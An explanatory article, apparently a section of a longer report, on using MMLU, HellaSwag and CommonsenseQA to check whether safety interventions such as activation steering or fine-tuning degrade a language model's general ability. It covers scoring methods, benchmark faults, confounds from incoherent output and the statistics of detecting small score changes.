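# Checking whether safety interventions degrade a language model's general ability: MMLU, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA as controls

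## Why test general ability when only behaviour was meant to change?

A capability control is a test of general ability that researchers run on a language model with and without a deliberate change, to see whether the change has harmed abilities it wasn't meant to affect. The unaltered model is the baseline. Here the change is a safety intervention, meant, for example, to make the model refuse dangerous requests, flatter its users less, or know less about pathogens. Researchers choose tests that have almost nothing to do with safety, usually multiple-choice quizzes such as MMLU (questions from 57 academic and professional subjects), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a short description) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

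### How an intervention reaches the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, and the layer adds its output to those numbers before they pass to the next layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Activations are temporary and depend on the text, whereas the model's weights are the billions of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how each layer processes any text.

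Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. A common version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. The trained share is typically under 1% of the parameters, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026).

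Other interventions aim at what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses circuit breaking as a comparison. This method trains LoRA matrices to point activations on harmful text in a direction unrelated to their original one, while keeping activations on benign text the same. A more radical approach is to keep harmful text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents with several terms from a biology blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. Companies also do this. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

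Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. At a chosen layer, software replaces a token's activations h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers as long as h, and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards some behaviour, a negative α pushes it away, and α = 0 gives back the baseline.

The vector usually comes from a subtraction. In the recipe that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made standard, researchers take a set of two-option questions about a behaviour. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They feed each question to the model twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of its opposite, and record the activations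 at that letter. With N such pairs,

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

which is the difference between the mean activations on the two sets. Since the two prompts in a pair are identical up to the last letter, most of what has nothing to do with the behaviour cancels. The effect can be striking. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B with a sycophancy vector added at α = 2 called it a great idea, and at α = −2 it objected on grounds of health.

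A value of α means little by itself because activations and steering vectors differ in length across layers and models. Raj therefore also reports a relative strength, which is the length of αv divided by the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer.

The steering formula does not limit the vector to relevant prompts. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the user's prompt, whatever the prompt's subject. Steering one concept can also shift others, according to evidence cited in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) maps such cross-effects among 67 behaviours in three models. Fine-tuning carries a similar risk because the altered weights process all text, not only the text that prompted the change. Yang and colleagues also observe that steering has an explicit setting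 for the strength of a behaviour, which a written instruction lacks. Researchers may be tempted to increase that setting when an intervention seems too weak.

### Cost

The simpler reason for a capability control is that a safety intervention might make the model less capable. A model that declines every dangerous request but can no longer answer chemistry questions is a poor substitute for the original, and its users will switch to other models.

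*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a loss of 16 points on MMLU when one method steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty. The method corrects only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary, which should limit side effects. On this model, however, neutral text also fell on the wrong side, so the method altered answers that needed no correction. The same method did little damage when steering towards compassion, a difference that would have been hard to predict from its design.

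Knowing the price also changes which version of an intervention one would choose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a variant of LoRA that tries to protect a model's existing safety training while the model learns something new. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned grade-school mathematics by ordinary LoRA got 68.5% of test problems right, and an automatic judge flagged 6.9% of its replies to safety questions as harmful. The safest SafeLoRA version brought harmful replies down to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%. Another SafeLoRA version had 3.2% harmful replies and 67.8% accuracy. Anyone looking only at the safety figures would take the first of the two and give up 18 points of accuracy for 0.7 points of safety. (The accuracy here is on the skill the model was learning, not on a general test, but the choice has the same shape.)

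Raj applies this reasoning when selecting how strongly to steer a model. For each behaviour, he chooses the steering strength with the largest effect while capping the drop in scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a science quiz. He tries caps of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and leaves the model unsteered if no useful strength stays within the cap.

### Confounding

Besides measuring any practical loss of ability, a control helps show whether the safety result is meaningful. A damaged model can score as safer or less safe merely because it no longer answers properly.

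If a safety intervention makes a model produce gibberish, its measured effect can depend on how the judge labels that gibberish. Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests, and it complies with 20 and refuses 80. After steering, it complies with 10, refuses 40, and answers the other 50 with strings such as "the the the the". An automatic judge that can only label replies harmful or harmless will probably call the gibberish harmless. The harmful-reply rate then falls from 20% to 10%, and the intervention seems to have halved the rate of harmful replies. But among the 50 coherent replies, the model complied with 10, which is 20%, the same as before steering. If the judge had labelled the gibberish harmful, the rate would have risen to 60%.

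Judges used in real studies can also count gibberish as safe. The judge in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) has to label as safe any reply with "only benign or non-actionable information". Repeated tokens might well fit that description, so the study runs a separate gibberish detector. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) give their judge a third label for incomprehensible replies and drop those replies from the denominator, as in the 10-out-of-50 calculation above. The correction hardly mattered in their data, since 99.8% of their result files had fewer than 5% incomprehensible replies. Research on removing knowledge has a similar problem, because a model that produces gibberish doesn't reveal the fact it was supposed to forget, whether or not it has forgotten it. *Forget Narrowly,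 Retain Broadly* (2026) therefore screens replies for loops and word salad.

A loss of ability can also make a model look less safe than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless tasks, one of which was to answer science questions with a single letter. Some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter too, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety judge, labelled many of these replies unsafe. After this training, the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27% to 49% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 7% to 36% for the 8-billion-parameter version. When the researchers read the outputs, they concluded that the judge was mislabelling a lack of capability as a lack of safety. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, warn that interventions on activations are especially prone to this problem,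 because a strong intervention can ruin a model's language before it meaningfully changes its behaviour. They count a reply as a successful attack only if it is both unsafe and coherent.

A separate test of ability is necessary even with gibberish filters, because a damaged model can still be fluent. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) has a category for comprehension failure, which includes replies that perform a different task from the one requested. Such replies pass any gibberish filter. A model that has become too confused to follow a harmful request will look well behaved, and testing whether it can still follow ordinary questions is one way to detect the confusion.

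### Why short multiple-choice tests

Speed matters a great deal in a general-ability test, because one steering experiment can produce hundreds of model versions to check. Raj combines four models, seven behaviours and eight non-zero strengths, which makes 224 steered versions. Each version answers 4,418 quiz questions, so the selection stage alone requires nearly a million answers. Yang and colleagues, who compare 23 methods on up to 500 target concepts, run MMLU on all 500 and reserve slower tests, such as competition mathematics, for a subset of 50.

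Scoring is also automatic. Each question has one right option, so software can check the model's choice without a second model as judge. This matters more here than in most research because judge models make mistakes on damaged output.

Familiarity is another reason to use these tests. Panickssery and colleagues ran MMLU on their steered models in 2023. Raj and Li, who use the same steering recipe, also run it, as do Yang, Luo and O'Brien, whose interventions extend to other kinds of steering, fine-tuning and filtered training data. Readers know roughly what a good score is, and reviewers now expect a table of scores. But habit is not the best reason to choose a test, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* notes that researchers usually check a small, hand-picked set of measures, and only after steering.

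General-ability tests are meant to be unrelated to the behaviour being changed. If a researcher steers a model towards honesty and its score on a truthfulness test changes, the change may be the intended effect, a side effect or both. If the researcher instead changes how much the model flatters its users, a drop in its geology score is easier to interpret, because flattery should not affect what the model knows about geology. The separation is less clear when the intervention removes knowledge. MMLU includes virology questions, and a model deliberately kept ignorant of dangerous biology may get some of them wrong by design.

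### The inference and its assumptions

Li and colleagues state an argument that most papers leave implicit. They had found that steering made models easier to talk into harmful answers, and they wanted to rule out a general deterioration of the models as the cause. They tested the steered models on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a factual quiz, and described the scores as virtually unchanged, though MMLU fell by as much as 8.5 points on Llama 2 7B. They concluded that the safety effect came from steering itself. The general argument is that damage to the model would have lowered the score, the score did not drop, and therefore the intervention did no damage. This argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that damage would have lowered the score.

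A benchmark score will reveal lost ability only if the test draws on whatever the intervention harmed and has enough questions to distinguish a loss worth caring about from chance. New errors must also not be offset by an equal number of new correct answers, which would leave the average unchanged. Finally, the model must score above chance before the intervention, so that its score can fall. Li and colleagues report that Gemma 7B scores 22.0% on MMLU at every setting, steered or not. Blind guessing among four options earns 25%, so the model showed no ability on MMLU that steering could reduce.

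The intervention has to run during the ability test exactly as it did during the safety evaluation, at the same layer and strength. Luo and colleagues point out that a method may preserve ability because it barely changes the model, so an unchanged score at a weak setting doesn't show that a strong setting preserves ability too. Success at choosing an option must also track the ability to write a sensible reply, which the safety evaluation depends on. The Qwen model with the 49% harmful rate gives reason for caution here, because training it to answer in single letters also raised its score on the multiple-choice science test from 78% to 87%.

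## What do the three tests contain, and how is a modified model scored on them?

MMLU, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA were designed to measure progress in language models, not to detect damage, so they contain questions that the models of 2018 to 2020 were meant to get wrong. Researchers who use the tests as capability controls use the same questions, and they have several ways of turning a model's output into a score. Both the questions and the scoring affect which kinds of damage a control can detect.

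### The questions

MMLU, the broadest of the three tests, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions per subject. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States medical licensing exam, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). One medical question describes a man with low blood calcium after a thyroid operation in which the surgeons tied off several vessels in his neck. The model must pick the vessel whose damage explains the low calcium.

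HellaSwag's items describe everyday events. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built them from short passages in video captions and on the how-to site WikiHow, keeping the real next sentence or two as the correct ending. In one item, a woman chases a dog around outside to give it a bath, and in the correct ending the dog gets wet and runs off again.

The three wrong endings are machine-written and were selected by adversarial filtering. An early GPT model generated many more endings than were needed, and a second model, BERT, was trained on part of the data to tell them from real ones. In the rest of the data, the software replaced the machine endings that BERT easily identified. The researchers repeated this with new random splits until BERT's accuracy stopped falling, and crowd workers then removed machine endings that seemed realistic to people. The remaining endings looked absurd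 to people but were often misclassified by the best classifier of 2019, though modern models don't make the same mistakes.

CommonsenseQA has shorter questions and five options. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, started from ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts by relations such as "is located at" or "causes". A crowd worker saw one concept, such as a river, and three others related to it in the same way, such as a waterfall, a bridge and a valley. The worker wrote a question for each of the three that had only that concept as its right answer, then added two more wrong options to each question. For the waterfall, the worker asked where on a river you could hold up a cup and catch water on a sunny day.

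| | MMLU | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in total | 15,908 | about 70,000 | 12,247 |
| Options per question | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Score by blind guessing | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Human score | 34.5% (crowd workers); about 89.8% (experts, estimated) | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| Best model at release | 48.9% | 47.3% | 55.9% |

The human scores are only roughly comparable. For HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, they measure the majority vote of five people on each question, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. The CommonsenseQA score also comes from only 100 questions. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues based the expert score on the top 5% of real exam candidates, and made an educated guess where they had no such scores.

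### Where models stand now

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can do it only on models with public weights. Most published controls use small or medium-sized ones. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B scores about 64% and Gemma-2-9B about 70% when the prompt contains one solved example. On HellaSwag, models with 1 to 2 billion parameters score between 41% and 69%, and two models with 32 billion score between 84% and 92%, depending on the scoring method. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and all three tests are almost certainly too easy to be informative for them.

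A test works best as a control when many of its questions are close to the limit of what the unmodified model can do, because a small loss of ability then turns some right answers into wrong ones. A model that scores 95% on a four-option test can still fall 70 points before it reaches chance, but most of the questions are easy for it, and it can lose a good deal of ability before it starts to miss them. MMLU is therefore a reasonable choice for an 8-billion-parameter model but a poor one for a frontier model.

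### Turning probabilities into an answer

In the original method of scoring MMLU, the prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples, presents the question with its lettered options, and ends with "Answer:". The software then compares the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the answer, so the model doesn't need to write a reply. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with examples and about 37.7% without, so a comparison has to use exactly the same prompt before and after the intervention.

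An invented item in HellaSwag's style describes a man who fills a kettle, sets it on its base and presses the switch. The possible endings are that he (A) waits for the water to boil, (B) drinks the tea, (C) puts the kettle in his pocket or (D) folds the tap. The unsteered model might give A a probability of 0.70, B 0.12, C 0.06 and D 0.04, leaving 0.08 for all other tokens. After steering, the probabilities might be 0.31, 0.27, 0.05 and 0.03, leaving 0.34 for all other tokens.

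A is the most probable letter both times, so the item still counts as correct and the score doesn't change. But A has gone from nearly six times as probable as B to barely more probable, and a third of the probability is now on tokens that aren't answers. Even if A had a probability of 0.03, the other letters had 0.01 each, and the remaining 0.94 went to tokens that begin nonsense, the software would record a correct answer. A model close to producing gibberish can therefore get full marks, as long as the right letter stays more probable than the other letters.

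HellaSwag usually relies on a different calculation, which leaves the letters out. The software appends each ending to the context in turn and asks how probable the model finds that text. For an ending of n tokens y₁ … yₙ after a context x, the total log-likelihood is

L = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and the ending with the highest value wins. Every extra token adds a negative number, so the total favours short endings. The usual remedy is to divide L by the length of the ending, in tokens or in bytes. The table applies both versions to the two leading options of the kettle item, with invented probabilities and one token per word.

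| Ending | Probability of each token | Total | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: "waits for the water to boil" | 0.05, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | −5.22 | −0.87 |
| Before: "drinks the tea" | 0.04, 0.40, 0.40 | −5.05 | −1.68 |
| After: "waits for the water to boil" | 0.03, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30, 0.70, 0.60 | −7.07 | −1.18 |
| After: "drinks the tea" | 0.05, 0.35, 0.35 | −5.10 | −1.70 |

The model gets this item wrong both before and after steering when endings are scored by the total, because the right ending is twice as long. It gets the item right both times when they are scored by the mean. Steering doesn't change the result under either method, even though it makes the right ending about six times less probable.

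Dividing by length doesn't remove the influence of length. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues found in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025, revised 2026) that longer HellaSwag endings tend to get a higher mean, because tokens become easier to predict as the preceding text grows. Llama 3.2 1B answered 72% of questions correctly when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it was not.

In generative scoring, the model is given the question and all its options and writes a reply, which software searches for a letter or number. This is closer to how people use a model, and it lets the model compare the options with each other. It also depends on the model following the format, which is why Chizhov and colleagues tried it only on their two 32-billion-parameter models. Qwen 2.5 scored 84% on HellaSwag by log-likelihood and 92% by generation, while OLMo 2 scored 87% and 86%. Qwen's eight-point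 difference, with the same weights, is larger than the losses that many capability controls are meant to detect, so a steered model's score can't be compared with a published score obtained by a different method.

### What a single forward pass leaves out

A forward pass is one run of a text through all the model's layers. Letter scoring takes one pass per question, and log-likelihood scoring takes one per option. In both, the text comes from the test, so the model never continues from its own words. When the model writes a reply, each word depends on the ones it has already written, so an odd word makes further odd words more likely. If steering continues during the reply, each new token also depends on the altered activations of earlier tokens.

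Suppose that steering gives each token a 0.2% chance of sending the reply off course for good. A one-token answer then stays on course 99.8% of the time, but a 500-token reply does so only about 37% of the time (0.998⁵⁰⁰). These numbers are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and models sometimes recover. Still, adding more multiple-choice questions would not reveal such a fault.

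The gap may be even wider for a method like that of Panickssery and colleagues, which doesn't add the steering vector to the user's prompt. If the same rule holds during a test scored by letter, the model processes nearly all the text without steering, and the vector can impair it on one or two tokens at most.

Some evidence of the difference comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They compared two methods of steering models to follow a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. Both methods change features, the separate patterns into which an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder decomposes activations. SPARE, an existing method, changes many features at once, while their own method, KPI, changes 8 to 15.

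When SPARE steered only at the last token of the prompt, Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score barely changed, going from 69.6% to 68.9%. With the same vectors, its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that models solve in writing, fell from 62.6% to 53.0%. Testing only on MMLU would have missed this loss of nearly ten points. Llama-3-8B lost about five points on GSM8K and none on MMLU. Reply length may not fully explain the difference, because arithmetic may be more fragile than factual recall.

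### How scoring choices hide or invent damage

Panickssery and colleagues changed MMLU in ways that make the results hard to interpret. They took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects and reduced the four options to two, the right answer and one wrong answer. They reported the average probability of the right answer instead of the share of questions answered correctly. Llama 2 13B Chat averaged 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. They concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance.

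With two options, a model that knows nothing averages 0.50. The unsteered model scored only 0.13 above that, and the worst setting, which subtracted the hallucination vector, lowered the score by 0.06. That is almost half of the model's margin over guessing, so the drop is more serious than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. However, these scores are averages of probabilities, so the model may have lost confidence more than knowledge.

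A simple model of guessing shows why fewer options make a test blunter. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among m options for the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/m

so a loss of knowledge Δk lowers the score by only Δk(1 − 1/m). If the model forgets 10% of the answers, its score falls by 8 points with five options, 7.5 with four and 5 with two. On the other hand, average probability has an advantage over accuracy, since it would have registered the fall from 0.70 to 0.31 in the kettle example. Reporting both, on the original four options, would combine the strengths of the two.

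The choice of which tokens to steer can matter far more. Zhang and colleagues first ran MMLU with steering only at the last token of the prompt, and SPARE's vectors seemed harmless. When they applied the same vectors at every token, SPARE's scores fell to between 23% and 30% on all three models, roughly the level of guessing, and the models produced fragments of web addresses. Gemma-2-9B scored exactly 22.95% with two different sets of SPARE vectors, which suggests that it was picking the same letter regardless of the question.

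KPI lowered scores much less, but the paper's description of its side effects as small is generous. With steering at every token, the two Llama models lost about half a point to two points, but Gemma-2-9B fell from 69.6% to 60.1% with one of its two sets of features. The right version of the test is the one that matches the intended use. Zhang and colleagues steer only the last prompt token in their main experiments, so the mild result is the relevant one for them. It doesn't show how a safety intervention that runs throughout a conversation would affect the model's general ability.

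Generative scoring can have the opposite problem and show damage that isn't there. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) edited a small part of the weights of Google's Gemma 4 models to stop them from getting stuck repeating text. They checked for side effects with five other tests but left out MMLU because its standard set-up allowed only a very short answer. These models begin with prose, so the limit cut off their replies. For the tests they kept, they allowed up to 8,192 tokens.

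They were right to drop the test, because a limit on reply length affects a comparison whenever the intervention changes how a model words its replies. Suppose that two versions of a model can both answer 80% of the questions correctly. The original names its letter before the limit in 90% of replies, but the version with safety training does so in only 60%, because it often opens with a caution. If the software counts unfinished replies as wrong, the scores are 72% and 48%, an apparent loss of 24 points even though the model's knowledge is unchanged. Training a model to be terse would produce a false gain in the same way. Evaluators can easily avoid these errors by allowing enough room for an answer and reporting the share of replies without a readable answer separately from the share of wrong ones.

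### Are the questions any good?

Careful scoring cannot fix a question that has no right answer, or one that a model can answer without the ability being tested. HellaSwag has the best-documented problems of the three tests. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, examine all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, which researchers normally use because the answers to the test set are secret. They gave Gemini each question with its official answer marked and had it check for a list of possible faults.

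| Fault | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language errors in the context | 30.9% | 46.1% | 23.6% |
| Language errors in the right ending | 24.1% | 17.3% | 27.3% |
| Language errors in a wrong ending | 68.6% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Nonsense in a wrong ending | 85.1% | 67.8% | 93.3% |
| Incoherent context | 4.0% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Incoherent right ending | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
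| Right ending illogical in context | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| More than one ending fits | 8.0% | 11.7% | 6.2% |
| Another ending fits best | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Ethical concerns | 4.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% |

One of the nonsensical endings recommends car seats made of vinyl, vinyl, vinyl or vinyl. A 2019 classifier might have failed to reject it, but a modern model assigns it a low probability whatever the context.

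Two people also annotated 100 of the questions, and their disagreements are a reason to treat some of the table with caution. On language errors, Gemini agreed with each of them about 70% to 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. On nonsense in wrong endings, Gemini agreed with one annotator in 79% of cases and with the other in 47%, while the two people agreed with each other in 40%. The 85% figure therefore depends heavily on what counts as nonsense. An earlier count by Edwin Chen, which Chizhov and colleagues cite, found errors in 36% of a sample of 300.

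In the more telling part of the audit, which does not depend on anyone's judgement, Chizhov and colleagues ran ten models on HellaSwag with the context removed, leaving only the four endings. They also ran the models with the context replaced by "Lorem ipsum" filler text. On average, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same without the context. The share was similar with the filler text, between 54% and 73% depending on the model and the scoring. Every model still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, and all ten correctly answered the same 18% of questions without the context.

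A better explanation than memorization is that the models can recognize wrong endings by their flawed writing. Llama 3.2 1B scored 65% when a wrong ending had language errors, against 62% overall, and 38% when the right ending was incoherent. Chizhov and colleagues think the models' having memorized the answers in training is not the main cause, since many wrong answers also stayed the same, and questions closely related to ones in HellaSwag's training set showed no significant difference.

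The context may still help with the 68% of questions, because a model may be able to reach the right ending from either the context or the clumsiness of the alternatives, and removing one clue leaves the other. For Qwen 2.5 32B, scored by log-likelihood, the context raised accuracy from about 62% to 84%. Chizhov and colleagues acknowledge that HellaSwag carries some useful signal. But the experiment does establish that a model can get most of its score by recognising well-formed English.

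*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same weakness by rewriting 1,600 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, in seven ways that test the same piece of everyday knowledge. Some versions reverse the question and ask for the context that best fits an ending, or change the story so that a different ending becomes right. On the English questions, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, while people stayed at about 96%. Plain rewording lowered scores only a little. Negation was the hardest change. Average accuracy across models was 9%, well below guessing, which suggests that models kept choosing the ending that would have been right without the "not". A model can therefore score well on HellaSwag with a rather shallow grasp of the situation.

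Some of MMLU's answer keys are wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts looked for unclear questions or options, wrong answer keys, and questions with no correct option or more than one. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample. The estimate for the whole test, which weights subjects by their size, is 6.49%.

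The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty, in many cases because the key marked the wrong option. The marked answer to one question was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In college chemistry and logical fallacies, more than 20% of the questions were faulty. Many faults are clerical. Software had split one chemistry question across the answer options and lost the last option, and an econometrics question refers to an equation 16 that is missing from the test.

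Gema and colleagues report that removing faulty questions changes which models rank highest. For example, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology. These rankings are much less reliable than their count of faulty questions. Only 43 of the sampled virology questions were sound, so the difference between first place at 93% and fifth place at 91% is a single question. Their table also shows GPT-4 falling from 91% to 43% on human sexuality once the faulty questions are removed. Removals on the scale they describe could not cause that drop, so a difference in how the two runs extracted answers is a more likely cause.

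CommonsenseQA has had no comparable audit, but the way it was built makes ambiguous questions likely. Talmor and colleagues showed each question to two checkers and kept it if at least one chose the intended answer, even if the other did not. In a sample of 100 questions, they found that 31% had a wrong option that differed from the right one mainly in how specific it was. In one question, about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, "child's room" is counted as correct and "own home" as wrong. *VarBench* (2024) lists 29 faulty items, including one where "indestructible" is counted as correct and "unbreakable" as wrong. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) argues more broadly that questions about everyday life usually have several answers of varying plausibility, with no single one objectively correct.

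### Which flaws survive a before-and-after comparison

For a capability control, these faults are less damaging than they would be for ranking models, because both versions of the model answer the same questions against the same key. If a share w of the questions is faulty, the measured change in score is

Δ = (1 − w)Δ_sound + wΔ_faulty

where the two terms on the right are the changes on sound and on faulty questions. If scores on the faulty questions don't change at all, MMLU's 6.49% shrinks a true loss of 10 points to about 9.4, which hardly matters. In virology the same loss would appear as 4.3 points.

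Faulty questions can also raise a model's score when it loses knowledge. If the answer key is wrong, a model that knows the right answer always misses the question, while one that has forgotten it and guesses will match the key a quarter of the time. Gema and colleagues also found that some models do as well or better on faulty law and logic questions than on sound ones, which suggests they may have memorised the key. An intervention that weakened those memories would lower the score without making the model less capable.

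Subtracting one score from another does not, however, correct for a test's insensitivity. If both versions of the model can answer a question without the ability that steering has harmed, both get it right and the difference is zero. As a rough calculation, suppose that steering left Qwen 2.5 32B fluent but completely unable to use the context. Its HellaSwag score should then drop from 84% to about 62%, which is what it gets with the context removed. Completely losing the skill that HellaSwag is supposed to measure would therefore lower the score by about 22 points, not the 59 that separate 84% from chance. Losing a tenth of that skill would lower it by about two points, which could easily fall within the sampling error of a small test. Damage to the model's sense of ordinary English should be much easier to detect.

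Comparing a model's scores before and after an intervention cancels out a fixed flaw in the test only if the intervention doesn't change the trait that the flaw rewards. HellaSwag's log-likelihood scores depend on the length of the endings, so an intervention that makes a model favour brief sentences could change its score without changing its common sense. Similarly, a steering vector built from questions with lettered answers could make the model favour one letter, which could distort its score on tests scored by answer letter. Shuffling the options, as Chizhov and colleagues did in their generative test, keeps such a preference from systematically favouring the right answer. Length has no equally simple fix, but a researcher can check whether the steered model gets worse mainly on questions whose right ending is the longest.

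## How large a loss can a small sample miss?

Any test score depends partly on which questions are in the test. A model that would answer 70% of all possible MMLU-style questions correctly might get 74 right in one set of 100 and 66 in another, with no change to the model. Researchers using a capability control have to distinguish a loss of ability from this chance variation. They can calculate in advance the smallest loss the test will reliably detect, and with 100 questions it is often larger than any loss they would accept.

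### Measuring the luck in a score

The standard error of a score is roughly how far it tends to fall from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by treating the test as a random draw from that supply. If the n questions have scores s₁ … sₙ with mean s̄, then

SE = √(Var(s) / n)

where Var(s) is the variance of the scores, or their average squared distance from the mean. When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this becomes

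SE = √(s̄(1 − s̄) / n)

For 70 right answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. Because the number of questions is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which here gives a range of 61% to 79%. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true score.

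A capability control uses a sample of questions to estimate how well the model would answer the other questions it might face, and the standard error measures the uncertainty in that estimate. The uncertainty remains even when the model is scored by log-likelihood and so gives the same answers every time. If the steered model gets three fewer right out of 100, it has got worse at those 100 questions, but its loss on other questions could be larger or smaller.

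Researchers usually compare two versions of a model with a significance test. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if two equally able versions would show one at least that large by chance less than 5% of the time. In practice, this means the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Power is the chance that the test gives a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80%.

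### Comparing a model with its baseline

The simplest comparison uses only the two average scores. If versions A and B have standard errors SE_A and SE_B, then the standard error of the difference is

SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

With 100 questions and both scores near 70%, it is 6.5 points. A drop must reach about 13 points before it is significant.

This formula is right if the two versions answered different questions. In a capability control they nearly always answer the same ones, and the formula then throws information away. A paired comparison subtracts the scores question by question, dᵢ = s_A,i − s_B,i, and uses the variance of those differences:

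SE_paired = √(Var(d) / n)

It is usually smaller because

Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

and the last term, the covariance, is positive when both versions find the same questions hard. If the test happens to contain too many hard questions, both scores suffer and the subtraction removes the effect.

When answers are scored as right or wrong, d is zero unless the answer flips, changing from right to wrong or the reverse between the two versions. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) uses this to simplify the variance of d to ρ − δ², where ρ is the share of answers that flip and δ is the change in accuracy.

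Suppose a model gets 70 questions out of 100 right before steering and 65 after, because eight right answers became wrong and three wrong ones became right. The unpaired interval for the change runs from −18 to +8 points. The paired variance is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075 per question, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval from about −11.4 to +1.4. Both intervals include zero, but only the unpaired one extends to a loss of 18 points.

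Pairing should help more here than in most comparisons of models. In Miller's invented examples of two rival models, their scores have a correlation of 0.37 to 0.64. If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong and accuracy stays near 70%, the correlation is about 0.76, and pairing then gives the precision of an unpaired test with about four times as many questions. A correlation that high is plausible for a lightly steered model, because it keeps all its original weights. Pairing requires only a record of which questions each version got right.

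### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test will find with the chosen power. In Miller's notation it is

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

The first bracket is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 for a 5% significance level and 80% power. A result has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of results to be significant. Under the root, ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores. The σ² terms measure how much each model's score on a single question varies between attempts, and K is the number of attempts. The σ² terms are zero when the software reads the answer from the model's probabilities, because every attempt then gives the same score.

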